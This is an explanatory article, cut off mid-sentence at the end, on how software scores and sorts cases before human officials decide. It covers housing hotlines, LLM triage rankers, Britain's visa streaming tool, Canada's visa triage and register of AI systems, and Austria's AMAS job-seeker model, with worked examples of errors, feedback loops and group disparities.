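# When software sorts cases before people decide: effects on autonomy, responsibility and discrimination

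## How software sorts cases before a person decides

Courts, hospitals, welfare offices, border agencies and employers often have more cases than their staff can examine carefully. Many run the cases through software first. The software scores, ranks or classifies each case, and then an official, judge, nurse or recruiter decides. Examples in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) include doctors choosing treatments by estimated health risk, banks granting loans by the risk of default, and judges weighing a defendant's risk of reoffending before trial.

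A person makes the final decision, but the software's output has already determined whether anyone reads the case, how soon, and how it is marked. This has led to a long debate about whether a formula discriminates more or less than informal judgement, how much freedom the person deciding still has, and who is responsible for a wrong outcome.

A city hotline for dangerous housing might receive a thousand reports a month of problems such as gas leaks, rotten stairs or no heating in January, while its inspectors have time to read only 150 closely. Child-protection hotlines have the same problem, with higher stakes. The city therefore uses a program to score each report first, usually by estimating how likely some outcome is, and the inspectors read the 150 with the highest scores. This scoring and selection, which happens before any person decides, is the sorting stage. The score of the 150th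 report is the threshold, the point at which the city starts to treat a report differently. The inspector, who formally decides after the sorting stage, is the decision-maker, and the tenant whose report is being sorted is the person judged.

Sorting can produce two kinds of error. A false positive is a case wrongly picked out, such as a harmless report among the 150. A false negative is a case wrongly passed over, such as a dangerous report among the other 850. The city cares about danger but has no record of it, only a file of past violation notices, so its programmers train the score to predict a notice. The notice is a proxy target, a measurable outcome that stands in for what people care about. Buildings whose tenants never dared to complain have few notices, even if their stairs are in bad condition.

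### Five designs

Software can stand between a case and the decision-maker in five ways, and one system may combine several of them.

Software acts as a gate when it lets some cases pass without human review. Canada's federal employment department has a machine-learning tool that looks for unemployment-benefit cases in which a recalculation would change nothing. The tool is a gate if staff then leave those cases alone. This example comes from *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Canadian government's public list of its AI systems.

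A queue determines the order in which people handle cases. In American emergency departments, a triage nurse commonly decides who goes first by giving each arrival one of five urgency levels, though software can do the ordering instead. In principle everyone in a queue gets a turn, but if urgent cases keep arriving, the people at the back may never get one. A shortlist excludes some cases from review entirely. A recruiter with 400 applicants, for example, opens only the 20 that the program ranked highest.

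A label is a score or category that software adds to a case file. The decision-maker still sees every case, along with its label. Canada's border agency has a tool called Fuzzy Search that ranks possible matches for travellers and goods and attaches security flags. Das and colleagues could not tell from the government's description whether officers treat a flag as advice, a mandatory trigger for screening, or a rule of thumb. The difference matters because a label that always triggers screening works as a gate.

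The software can also set a default, the outcome that follows unless a person changes it. A recommendation, by contrast, explicitly suggests what to do and has no effect until someone follows it. Deciding against either is an override. How far a decision-maker may depart from a default or recommendation depends on their discretion, the room they have to choose between lawful outcomes.

*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who places homeless households and can override the default placement only a fixed number of times over a fixed number of periods. The default might be a bed in an emergency shelter, while an override gives the household one of the few places in transitional housing. The caseworker does best by using an override only when today's gain exceeds the expected value of saving it. With one override and two periods left, that value is the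 average gain the last period will offer. If half of all periods offer no gain and the other half offer 10 units on average, the value is 5, so the caseworker passes up a real gain of 4 today. A low override rate is therefore weak evidence that the caseworker agreed with the defaults. In records from St. Louis, overrides towards a service rose when recent departures had freed places in it, as one would expect from the model.

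Readers may also accept the output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that psychologists documented it long before current AI, in aviation for example, and that it matters especially where a person formally decides but a machine guides the decision. The European Union's AI Act uses the term in its rule on human oversight, which requires that the overseers of high-risk systems can stay aware of the tendency and can disregard, override or reverse the output (*Article 14*, European Commission's consolidated text).

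### What the reader can repair

Suppose the hotline receives 1,000 reports, 50 of which describe serious danger. The software selects 150 reports for inspectors to read, including 35 of the 50 serious ones. Even inspectors who make no mistakes will miss the other 15, because those are among the 850 reports that nobody reads.

Real inspectors do err. Suppose they recognise 28 of the 35. They have then found 28 of 50, or 56 per cent, and the figure splits into two parts:

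28/50 = 35/50 × 28/35

share found overall = share passed on by the sort × share the reader recognises

The share of cases found equals the share the software sends to inspectors multiplied by the share of those that the inspectors find. Here, 35 of the 50 cases reach the inspectors, who find 28 of them, so the overall share is 35/50 × 28/35 = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The rule holds for other numbers too, because the number of cases sent to inspectors cancels out. Neither share can exceed one, so the product can't exceed the smaller of them. If the inspectors missed nothing they were sent, they would find 7 more cases. If the software sent them 45 of the 50 instead, they would find 8 more at their current accuracy.

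A person who reviews the flagged reports can catch false positives. The pile of 150 contains 115 harmless reports, and an inspector who rejects nine in ten of those leaves only about 12 needless visits. But the inspector cannot recover cases that the software wrongly left out, so an agency's promise that a person reviews every flagged case protects only against false positives.

The sort can still be useful. If the inspectors drew 150 reports at random, they would see 7 or 8 dangerous ones on average, compared with 35 using the program. A fairer comparison would be with an experienced clerk who skims all 1,000 reports. How formal scoring compares with that kind of informal judgement is an empirical question.

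The rule also shows where each design has its effect. Gates and shortlists limit the share of cases passed on to a person, and so does a queue when time runs out before every case is reviewed. A label leaves that share at 100 per cent but can change how carefully the reader checks each case. A low score on a dangerous report may lead an inspector to miss a danger they would have caught unaided, while a high score may make them more attentive. A default formally passes the case on, but if nobody opens the file, the effect is the same as if it had been held back.

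### Errors that leave no record

The inspectors visit the 115 false positives every month and may well complain about them. They don't learn of the 15 false negatives because nobody inspects those addresses, so the city's records contain no findings for them.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a decision-maker observes the features X of a case and computes a score f(X). A marker O equals 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The decision-maker sees the true outcome Y only when O = 1.

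The city can calculate that 35 of the 150 hotline reports it read were serious, about 23 per cent. It cannot calculate that it caught 35 of the 50 serious reports in the example, because it doesn't know how many of the unread reports were serious. The same missing information undermines any test of a better program because, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the test data come from the decision system that the new program is supposed to improve. Retraining doesn't solve this by itself. If the city retrains its program on the reports it has read, the program learns more about the kinds of building the city already reads about, and kinds that score low continue to score low.

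Which errors go undetected depends on the setting. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, use bail as their example. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether that defendant would have returned to court or committed another crime, so needless detentions go undetected.

One remedy is to read a random sample of the low-scoring reports. Reading 100 of the 850 would use up two thirds of the month's capacity, and the sample would contain fewer than two dangerous cases on average. Some misses come to light without such checks, as when a staircase collapses, but those are the worst cases and a poor guide to the rest.

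### Scarce places and gaps between groups

Capacity matters in another way when software sorts cases to allocate something people want, such as housing. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two rules for doing this.

Under the hierarchical rule, the agency ranks categories of people by need, serves everyone in the top category, then everyone in the next, and continues until the places run out. The category in which they run out is the cutoff category. Everyone above it has a chance of 1 and everyone below it a chance of 0. Moon and Guha assume that people inside it have equal chances:

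chance in the cutoff category = (B − S) / n

B is the number of places, S the number of people in all higher categories, and n the number in the cutoff category. With 50 places and 40 people in higher categories, 10 places are left for the 160 people in the cutoff category, so the chance is 10/160, or about 6 per cent.

Under the weighted rule every category gets a slice of the places from the start. If category i has weight w and n members, and all the weights add up to W, then

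chance in category i = wB / (nW), up to a maximum of 1

An example with two groups, X and Y, of 100 people each illustrates the effect of scarcity under the hierarchical rule. The high-need category holds 30 people from X and 10 from Y. The remaining 70 from X and 90 from Y are in the lower category.

| Places | Share of X served | Share of Y served | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of X to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
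| 120 | 65% | 55% | 10 | 1.2 |
| 80 | 47.5% | 32.5% | 15 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 30% | 10% | 20 | 3 |
| 20 | 15% | 5% | 10 | 3 |

When there are many places, most go to people in the lower category, where Y is well represented, so the two groups have similar chances of getting one. As places become scarce, only people in the high-need category get them, and each group's chance depends on how many of its members are in that category. The gap between the groups is the same number of percentage points in the first and last rows, but members of X are a fifth more likely to get a place in the row with more places and three times as likely in the row with fewer.

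The ratio goes no higher than 3 here because the top category contains three members of X for each member of Y. If it contained 39 members of X and one of Y, the ratio would reach 39. When a program scores people individually, each person becomes a category of one, so the first few places can all go to one group. This is what Moon and Guha mean when they say that relative gaps can grow without limit, while the gap in points stays bounded.

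With equal weights for the two categories, the weighted rule keeps the ratio at about 1.5 as the number of places falls from 80 to one. But with 20 places, it gives 10 of them to people in the lower category while 30 people in the high-need category go without, a drawback that deserves as much attention as the benefit.

Group X does better in every row. This is a disparity, meaning a difference in outcome rates between groups, whatever its cause. It is unwarranted only if people with the same true need fare differently according to their group. The table does not show whether they do, because members of X may really be in greater need, or the assessment may pick up their kind of need more readily.

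Moon and Guha applied both rules to shelter counts from Toronto, ranking families above single adults, and compared the results for refugees and everyone else. With housing available for 5 per cent of the shelter population, the hierarchical rule housed 5.5 per cent of refugees and 4.4 per cent of the others. The gap is only about one percentage point, but it means refugees were about 26 per cent more likely to get housing. The weighted rule, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 that Moon and Guha chose arbitrarily, halved that relative difference to 13 per cent. These figures come from a simplified model that assumes a single round of allocation and no discrimination within any category. Caseworkers' discretion could widen or narrow the gaps.

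### Kinds of sorter

The simplest sorter is a points rule. For years many American communities ranked homeless people with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which added up points for answers on topics such as health, income and legal trouble. For a single adult, 0 to 3 points meant low priority, 4 to 7 medium and 8 or more high. Anyone with the form can recalculate the total, but researchers have documented racial bias and weak predictive power in the questionnaire.

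A regression replaces the hand-picked points with weights that a statistician estimates from past cases. Other machine learning methods let the program search for combinations of features that predict the outcome, which can improve the prediction but makes the score harder to explain. Any flaws in the proxy target and the selective records described above affect both approaches.

A language model, by contrast, takes the text of the case file as input and answers a question about it. Nobody has decided how to weigh different kinds of error against each other unless someone writes that into the instructions.

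Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, tested three small open models as rankers. They showed each model pairs of homeless households from St. Louis or emergency patients from a Boston hospital, asked which should come first, and combined the answers into a ranking. A model's answers can form a circle, with household A before B, B before C, and C before A. Separately, they can produce a different ranking when the model is asked the same questions again.

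On the 698 families in the data, the model Qwen put about 5 per cent of all triples in a circle (A above B, B above C, C above A), and Llama about 3 per cent; coin flips would give 25. Qwen's rankings were steadier, however. Two runs, each on a fresh sample of pairs, disagreed about the order of about 3.5 per cent of all pairs of families, against 6 per cent for Llama. In all four datasets Llama had the fewest circles and Qwen the highest agreement between runs, though the three models were nearly level on agreement for the emergency patients. When there is a circle, a family's place depends on how the ranking method breaks it. A model could also score perfectly on both measures and still rank families wrongly, because it can be consistently biased. The three models are very small by the standards of 2026, so little can be inferred from these percentages about the leading ones.

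Stronger models seem to rank cases well, and the difficulty shifts to the threshold for acting. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) revisited a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that had caught only 48 per cent of emergencies in written patient cases while needlessly sending about 10 per cent of the other patients to hospital. They asked several models, as separate questions, how likely each patient was to need emergency care and what the patient should do.

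The two answers together reveal a model's threshold. If missing an emergency is c times as bad as a needless referral, and the probability of an emergency is p, the expected harm is p × c from staying home and 1 − p from going. Going is better once p exceeds 1/(1 + c), which is one half if both errors are equally bad and one sixth if a miss is five times as bad.

All the models ranked the patients well. Given one emergency and one non-emergency at random, they assigned the emergency the higher probability at least 95 per cent of the time. But their unstated thresholds for calling a case an emergency differed. The models other than GPT-5-mini, which is reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, caught between 94 and 100 per cent of emergencies, with false alarms for 12 to 28 per cent of the remaining patients. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that missing an emergency was five or ten times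 as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, with no increase in such referrals. They could not rebuild ChatGPT Health itself, and the threshold does not explain all the emergencies it missed. Still, a hospital that installs such software without stating how it weighs missed emergencies against needless referrals accepts a threshold it has not seen and that perhaps nobody chose.

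### Sorting systems in the Canadian government

Canada's federal government published its first public register of AI systems on 28 November 2025. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), the register covers 42 institutions and more than 400 systems, and leaves out AI inside low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers.

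Das and colleagues read all 409 entries. About 86 per cent of the systems are for government employees, so the public rarely meets them directly. About 39 per cent were in production and 44 per cent were still in development. Many translate, summarise or answer questions about documents rather than sort cases. But Das and colleagues write that "a large subset" helps staff to prioritise work, and that others flag anomalies for a closer look. They don't report how many systems are in either group.

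Most systems that sort people need personal information, so the number of entries that may use it gives a rough upper limit on how many such systems the register contains. About 88 entries are listed as using personal information, and another 100 or so do not specify their data. The actual number of people-sorting systems is probably well below the total for these two groups.

However, the government has over 200 departments and agencies, and the register is incomplete. The first version does not list Chinook, at least under that name. Immigration staff use this well-known program to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits. The entries also include little about how officers are supposed to handle a score or a flag. A second version was in draft in June 2026 and due for publication by the end of the year, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan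 on Open Government Commitment*.

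## Visa applications sorted by risk in Britain and Canada

Visa offices have the same problem as the housing hotline, on a much larger scale. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, processed about 2.9 million applications in the year to March 2016, more than three quarters of them for short visits. From 2015 to August 2020 it sorted applications with a program called the streaming tool. David Bolt, then Britain's independent inspector of borders and immigration, examined two of the offices that used it, and his report, *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017), explains how the sorting worked.

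### Green, amber and red

Applicants filled in an online form, then gave their fingerprints and documents at a local centre. A clerk entered the application, and the tool ran it through a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions that ended in a rating of green for low risk, amber for medium or red for high. The Home Office regularly updated the tool with data on past abuses, such as visitors breaking the conditions of their visas. An entry clearance officer then saw the rating and granted or refused the visa.

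The Home Office confirmed that nationality was one of the tool's inputs in a letter to the groups that later challenged it, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020). According to the same post, officials kept a list of "suspect" nationalities whose applications automatically received a red rating. British equality law generally forbids public bodies from treating people worse because of their nationality, but a minister can authorise officials to examine applications from some nationalities more rigorously, and the Home Office relied on such an authorisation.

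The rating determined how much work an application received. Amber and red ones called for extra checks, which could mean verifying documents, phoning an employer or interviewing the applicant's British sponsor. The daily targets allowed time for this. These are the figures for visit visas in Croydon, south London, in January and February 2017:

| Rating | Applications | Daily target per officer | Share refused |
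|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 75 | 3.64% |
| Amber | 3,662 | 35 | 18.92% |
| Red | 6,421 | 25 | 51.41% |

In a working day of seven and a half hours, an officer had six minutes for a green application and 18 for a red one. Managers had to review any decision that went against the rating, such as refusing a green application or granting a red one. Decisions that matched the rating were subject only to general quality checks, for which Croydon had few managers to spare.

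### The legal challenge

In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, and Foxglove, a legal non-profit, asked a court to declare the tool unlawful. Their barristers' summary, *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (Monckton Chambers, 2020), lists direct race discrimination, an irrational feedback loop and encouragement of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. The challengers also argued that the minister had authorised only closer examination, but the ratings were influencing the decisions themselves.

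EachOther's *Digital hostile environment* quotes a Home Office spokesman who replied, "The streaming tool is only used to allocate applications, not to decide them." He added that the tool indicated whether an application might need more or less scrutiny and complied with equality law.

On 3 August 2020 government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. They denied that the tool was discriminatory. The Home Office stopped using it four days later. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* calls this the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm, but the case ended before a court ruled on the arguments.

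### What allocation can do by itself

Suppose that officers ignore the ratings entirely when they weigh the evidence, as the Home Office's defence implies. Unequal scrutiny can still produce unequal refusals. For any group of applicants,

refusal rate = f × d + (1 − f) × w

where f is the share who should be refused under the rules, d the share of those whom officers detect, and w the share of sound applicants whom officers refuse by mistake.

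Suppose two nationalities have 1,000 applicants each, and 10 per cent of the applications in each group are bad. The first nationality gets quick green checks, which detect 30 per cent of the bad applications and lead officers to wrongly refuse 1 per cent of the sound ones. Officers refuse 30 + 9 = 39 people. The second gets thorough red checks, which detect 90 per cent of the bad applications. These checks also turn up more harmless oddities, such as an employer who doesn't answer the phone, so officers wrongly refuse 4 per cent of the sound applicants. They refuse 90 + 36 = 126 people. The second nationality's refusal rate is more than three times as high, although its members are no less honest and no officer was biased. This unwarranted disparity comes entirely from how the checks were allocated.

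These numbers are invented, and the real gap in Croydon was much wider. If scrutiny explained the whole gap and no refusals were wrongful, at least 51 per cent of green applicants would also have deserved refusal, and officers would have missed 93 per cent of those cases. That is hard to believe, so some of the gap must have come from real differences in risk, wrongful refusals or officers following the colours.

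The evidence that officers followed the colours is mixed. Bolt warned in 2017 that the tool could become a "de facto decision-making tool". Managers told the inspectors that a rating was only an indicator, yet appeared to rely on it when inspectors disputed particular decisions. But officers granted nearly half of the red visit applications. They also granted 72 per cent of the red applications to settle in Britain and 62.5 per cent of the amber ones, the opposite of the pattern expected if the colours determined results. Settlement applications had a single target of 12 a day whatever their colour, so time pressure may partly explain the difference between visit and settlement decisions, though people who want to settle also differ from tourists in many other ways.

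The Home Office strongly rejected the 2017 warning. Bolt (2020), in *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme*, later accepted that officers did not refuse red applications automatically. But officers in Croydon were granting 99.5 per cent of green applications, and Bolt was less sure that officers were assessing each one on its merits. Some officers complained of over-reliance on the tool, while managers answered that it only highlighted known risks.

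The review rule gave officers a reason to follow the colour rating, because only those who disagreed with it had to satisfy a manager. For an officer who was unsure about a case and behind on the day's target, the rating therefore worked somewhat like a default. Bolt documents the rule, but its effect on doubtful cases is an inference. Visitors who were refused had little recourse, because the Home Office's internal review of refusals excluded visit visas.

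### How refusals can feed the next rating

A nationality could get onto the suspect list if it had many "adverse events". These included overstaying and illegal work but also, according to UK Human Rights Blog, refused visa applications.

Suppose the Home Office lists any nationality with a refusal rate above 5 per cent. The first of the two nationalities is unlisted, so its applications get quick checks and 3.9 per cent are refused, which keeps it off the list. The second is already listed, perhaps because of one bad year long ago, so its applications get thorough checks and 12.6 per cent are refused, which keeps it on. If officials swapped the two, their refusal rates would swap as well, and would seem to justify the new list just as strongly.

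The blog's account of the authorisation supports the first half of this argument, because refusals counted towards a nationality's place on the list and red applications had far more refusals. It is not known whether the loop kept any nationality on the list, because the Home Office never published the tool's full workings and a nationality with many refusals may also have had many overstayers.

### Nationality returns

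The replacement did not use nationality at first. Clerks checked applications against four criteria: recent travel to Britain, Ireland or much of Europe, a trip costing no more than a tenth of the applicant's annual income, two years of steady work by the applicant or a sponsor, and a stay of under a month. Applications that met at least three went to junior officers as "non-complex", and the rest went to senior officers as "complex".

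Nationality returned as a sorting factor in October 2021, under a new ministerial authorisation, and a partly automated version called the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS) followed in November. In *An inspection of visit visa operations*, Bolt's successor, Neal (2023), counted 41 risk profiles that sent applications to the complex route, covering 21 nationalities. The only rule based on nationality alone sent applicants of four low-risk nationalities to the non-complex route. One broad profile was based on a finding that about 6 per cent of the people who matched it had claimed asylum after getting a visa.

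The feedback problem is now narrower but remains. A nationality can qualify for the list through asylum claims or through refusals under two paragraphs of the immigration rules on false information and deception. Officials find more forged documents where they look harder. In one week, the applications that CARS sent for extra checks in Croydon yielded 80 to 100 forgeries.

Neal judged that the system appeared to comply with equality law and found little sign that routing swayed decisions. There was no evidence of it in 81 of 100 sampled files. In the other 19, the officer had noted taking the route into account, which staff said was standard wording. But routing did affect how long applicants waited. Of the applications received on 1 November 2022, officers settled 92 per cent of the non-complex ones within 15 working days but only 50 per cent of the complex ones, although the fee was the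 same.

Some staff had also made their own sorting rules. One office required staff to refer every first-time traveller from Africa to a senior caseworker, although official policy did not require this. Removing nationality from a program does not stop people from using it informally, and informal rules are harder for inspectors to find.

The Home Office also uses software to pick out planned marriages that may be shams. A legal letter reported by Local Government Lawyer argues that the tool's results appear to disadvantage some nationalities. The letter also argues that if no person reviews the cases marked "fail" before an investigation starts, the software is taking a decision that the law reserves for the Home Secretary's officers.

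### Canada automates some approvals

Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort temporary resident (visitor) visa applications submitted from abroad. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from the one on the federal register, examined the department's official impact assessment, applicants' discussions on Reddit and an outside review of the model.

The software sorts applications into tiers by complexity. For some routine applications, it also determines that the applicant is eligible, meaning that they meet the conditions for a visit. An officer still checks whether the applicant is admissible, for instance whether a criminal record bars entry, and can reconsider eligibility if they find a reason to. Officers make the final decision on every application, and only they can refuse one. According to the impact assessment, they do not know the sorting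 rules and receive no information about the system's analysis.

Even when only people can refuse applications, scrutiny can still be unequal. Suppose that two groups of 1,000 applicants each include 100 who should be refused, spread evenly through the group. The software approves the eligibility of 800 people in the first group and 300 in the second. Officers examine the rest and detect 80 per cent of the bad applications among them. They therefore refuse 16 of the 200 people they examine in the first group and 56 of the 700 in the second. A rule that is good at recognising sound applications would shrink the gap, because it would automatically approve few bad ones.

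In its assessment, the department gave the system an impact level of 2 out of 4, meaning moderate and reversible effects. This level requires peer review, basic tests for bias and a way for people to override the system. The department rated the impact on applicants' rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because only approvals are automatic. The assessment mentions tests for bias by gender but contains little about nationality. Many of the supporting documents are not public.

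The National Research Council, a federal research body, carried out the peer review. It found that the model was a decision tree, praised the approach as "excellent, simple and clear" and endorsed retraining every three months. It also recommended trying more complex models, but the department kept decision trees because they are easier to explain. Refusals made up a small share of the training data, which suggests that the model learns from officers' past decisions. If so, it can reproduce their mistakes, and it uses past approval as a stand-in for whether an applicant is a genuine visitor. The reviewers mainly assessed the modelling, so their praise is not evidence of how officers behave once the software has sorted their files.

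### What applicants see

Das and colleagues collected about 3,200 Reddit posts on Canadian immigration. Only about 5 per cent belonged to the three topics specific to temporary resident visas: reasons for refusal, waiting times, and when and how to apply. People compared bank balances and tried to work out what had counted against them. One described a friend who had applied for a transit visa for a four-hour layover, reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for it, and was refused for insufficient funds. Another wanted her parents with her for the birth of her child and feared that a second refusal would hurt their chances of getting a visa later.

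The posts show that a decision tree an auditor can follow does not help an applicant who never sees it. They also suggest that "moderate" poorly describes a refusal or a long wait for some families. But the people who wrote them chose to post, often because something had gone wrong, and they rarely mention the software, so the posts cannot show whether the triage caused any particular refusal or delay.

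Some of the complaints may concern Chinook, a separate program in use since 2018. It is based on Microsoft Excel and condenses application files into simplified views so that officers can work faster. The department says that Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions. Lawyers have objected that officers relied on these summaries and sent out generic refusals from templates. Unlike the triage system, which affects whether an application needs an officer's finding on eligibility, Chinook affects how much of the file the officer reads.

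### Automatic approval in the European Union

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) applies the same principle to travellers who don't need a visa. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) explains that software checks each application against EU, Europol and Interpol databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If nothing matches, the system issues the authorisation automatically. Otherwise, officials in the responsible country examine the application and decide, so only a person can refuse it.

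Palmiotto expected ETIAS to start in mid-2025, but the EU later moved the launch to the last quarter of 2026. How ETIAS affects refusals will depend heavily on the risk indicators, because no human reviews travellers who match none of them. Palmiotto argues that the EU's rules on automated decisions also cover automatic approvals.

### Showing the officer the sort, or hiding it

Britain showed officers the risk rating, while Canada withholds the analysis from them. Withholding it protects against confirmation bias, since officers cannot defer to a rating they have not seen. It does not prevent unequal scrutiny, because some applications still receive more checks than others, whatever the officer believes.

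Hiding the software's sorting from officers also has drawbacks. Home Office managers told Neal that officers who don't know about a known risk may make the wrong decision. Officers in Croydon and Liverpool also reported correcting a growing number of routing errors, caused by clerks mistyping or leaving out information. They could do this only because they knew how the software had routed the application. A Canadian officer is less likely to notice such a mistake and cannot tell an applicant why one file took longer than another.

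An office also cannot completely hide how the software sorted a case. A Canadian officer who receives a file with eligibility already approved knows how it was sorted, and may guess that files without that approval did not qualify for it. Under CARS, officers can tell a case's route from their own grade. An office could leave out the overall rating and name only what to check, such as a bank statement from a firm linked to forgeries. This would keep the useful warning, though the officer would still know that something had raised suspicion.

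An office could measure how much a visible rating affects decisions by giving officers the same files with and without the rating and comparing the refusals. The British inspectors relied on interviews, observation and samples of files, which cannot show whether officers refused an application because of its rating or because of the risk the rating was meant to measure.

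## Job seekers sorted into service groups in Austria

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), told its advisers to discuss the software's score with the job seeker, whereas Britain only showed the rating to its visa officers and Canada hid it from its officers. The AMS began developing its scoring system, AMAS, in 2016, tested it from late 2018 and planned to make it compulsory for advisers on 1 January 2021. The data protection authority banned it before that date, and the courts spent the next five years on the case, including the question of whether the adviser or the software made the decision.

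AMAS estimated each job seeker's chance of finding work and put them into one of three groups. The group affected what help the adviser could offer.

### Two predictions and three groups

*Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) defines finding work in two ways. The short-term prediction was the chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months. The long-term prediction was the chance of at least 180 days within two years. People with a short-term chance above 66 per cent went into the high group, and people with a long-term chance below 25 per cent went into the low group. Everyone else went into the middle group.

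The AMS wanted to spend most of its money on the middle group. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in the AMS's experience, expensive programmes did not significantly improve the other two groups' chances of being hired. The high group would get quick help with finding a vacancy and little training. Outside providers would take over intensive individual support for the low group. In its explanation for clients, the AMS said this would free advisers' time for the middle group.

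Job seekers in the low group would have kept access to 90 to 95 per cent of support measures, but not to expensive specialised training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

### How the score adds up

The model is a logistic regression. It starts from a constant, adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each attribute, and converts the total into a probability:

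probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Holl and colleagues published one example of the equation. It estimates the short-term chance at the start of unemployment for people with a complete four-year record. Other versions covered later stages of unemployment and people with gaps in their records, such as young people and migrants.

| Attribute | Change to the total |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0.10 |
| Woman | −0.14 |
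| Care duties (counted only for women) | −0.15 |
| Age | 30 to 49: −0.13; 50 or over: −0.70 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Citizenship | other EU country: +0.16; outside the EU: −0.05 |
| Education | apprenticeship or vocational school: +0.28; higher school or university: +0.01 |
| Production job | +0.17 |
| Regional labour market | type 2: −0.34; type 3: −0.18; type 4: −0.83; type 5: −0.82 |
| Under 1,028 days in work over the past four years | −0.74 |
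| Years with an earlier AMS case | one: +0.65; two: +1.19; three or four: +1.98 |
| An earlier case lasting 180 days or more | −0.80 |
| Earlier AMS programme | supportive measure: −0.57; training: −0.21; subsidised job: −0.43 |

None of these attributes applies to a man under 30 who has Austrian citizenship, only compulsory schooling, good health, a service job, steady past work and no earlier AMS case, and who lives in a type 1 region. His total is 0.10, which gives a chance of 52 per cent.

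Repeated unemployment raises the score, probably because seasonal workers often lose a job and soon find another. Having taken part in a programme lowers it, perhaps because advisers chose people with poor prospects for programmes, so the lower score doesn't show that the programmes did harm. Still, someone who accepted a training course would have started their next spell of unemployment with a lower score than an otherwise identical person who had not.

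The categories are also coarse. A school-leaving certificate counts the same as a university degree. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), recorded that the model did not include motivation, addiction, debt or housing.

### Two job seekers on either side of the line

Suppose a man and a woman both match the profile above, except that each had one short earlier case with the AMS and took part in no programme. The earlier case adds 0.65.

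man: 0.10 + 0.65 = 0.75, which gives 67.9 per cent

woman: 0.10 + 0.65 − 0.14 = 0.61, which gives 64.8 per cent

The man is above the 66 per cent line and goes into the high group. The woman is below it and goes into the middle group, unless her long-term chance is under 25 per cent, which is very unlikely for someone with these short-term prospects. Care duties would lower her chance to 61.3 per cent but leave the man's at 67.9 per cent.

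Here the lower score helps the woman, because the AMS planned to spend the most on the middle group. Near the other line, a lower long-term score would cost her access to the expensive courses. Holl and colleagues did not print the long-term equation, so the same calculation is not possible there, but they did report how many people fell into each group. Among those with complete records at the start of unemployment, the figures were:

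| | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| Women | 21% | 74% | 5% |

The middle column is the total minus the other two. On these figures, women were more likely than men to be in the middle group, which got the most support, and also more likely to be in the low group. The public argument was mostly about the model's negative coefficient for being a woman, but whether that coefficient hurts a woman depends on which threshold she is near. It can move her from the high group into the middle group, or from the middle group into the low one.

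The low group made up 4 per cent of cases with complete records at the start, 45 per cent of those still open after a year and 65 per cent of those still open after two years.

Holl and colleagues also checked the predictions against what happened. The predictions were right for 80 per cent of the high group and 85 per cent of the low group. Of about 440,000 cases, 32 per cent were in the high group, so roughly 28,000 people were classed as likely to find work soon but did not. About 2,600 people in the low group found work despite being predicted not to. Most of these errors therefore affected people who would have received little help because they were predicted to find work without it. The model recalculated chances every three months for the first two years, so some of these people would have moved to the middle group later.

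### What the adviser could change

In training slides from April 2020, the AMS (2020) called the score a "second opinion" and said that advisers make the decisions, but it listed exceptions. An AMS rule determined the group for young people and people with a promised job, and a further step called the *Perspektivencheck* (prospects check) could override the adviser's decision.

In other cases the adviser met the job seeker, discussed their chances and agreed a support plan with them. Advisers could correct the group the software had assigned, and the software could not later overwrite the correction. If the job seeker disagreed with the adviser's assessment, the adviser had to record that in the plan.

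The labour ministry's leaflet *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (BMASGK, 2019) says that the model "proposes" a group, which would make the result a recommendation. But the calculated group stood unless the adviser changed it, so it also worked as a default. Advisers, like staff in Britain's visa offices, needed a reason only when they disagreed with the software, even if no AMS rule required them to justify a correction in writing.

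Time pressure gave advisers another reason to accept the group the software assigned. According to *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, one aim of the system was to give advisers the most accurate assessment in the shortest possible time, so that they could handle more cases. An adviser who questioned the score in every interview would lose some of the time saved.

Tying services to groups creates a separate problem. An adviser might agree that a 52-year-old welder with a back injury has poor prospects but think that an expensive retraining course would help him a lot. If the low group has no access to the course, she can get him in only by recording that his prospects are better than she believes, because the form lets her dispute his chances but not what he should be offered. It is unclear how strictly the AMS would have enforced the exclusion, because VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on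 Algorithm* reports that advisers were still meant to decide who received expensive training.

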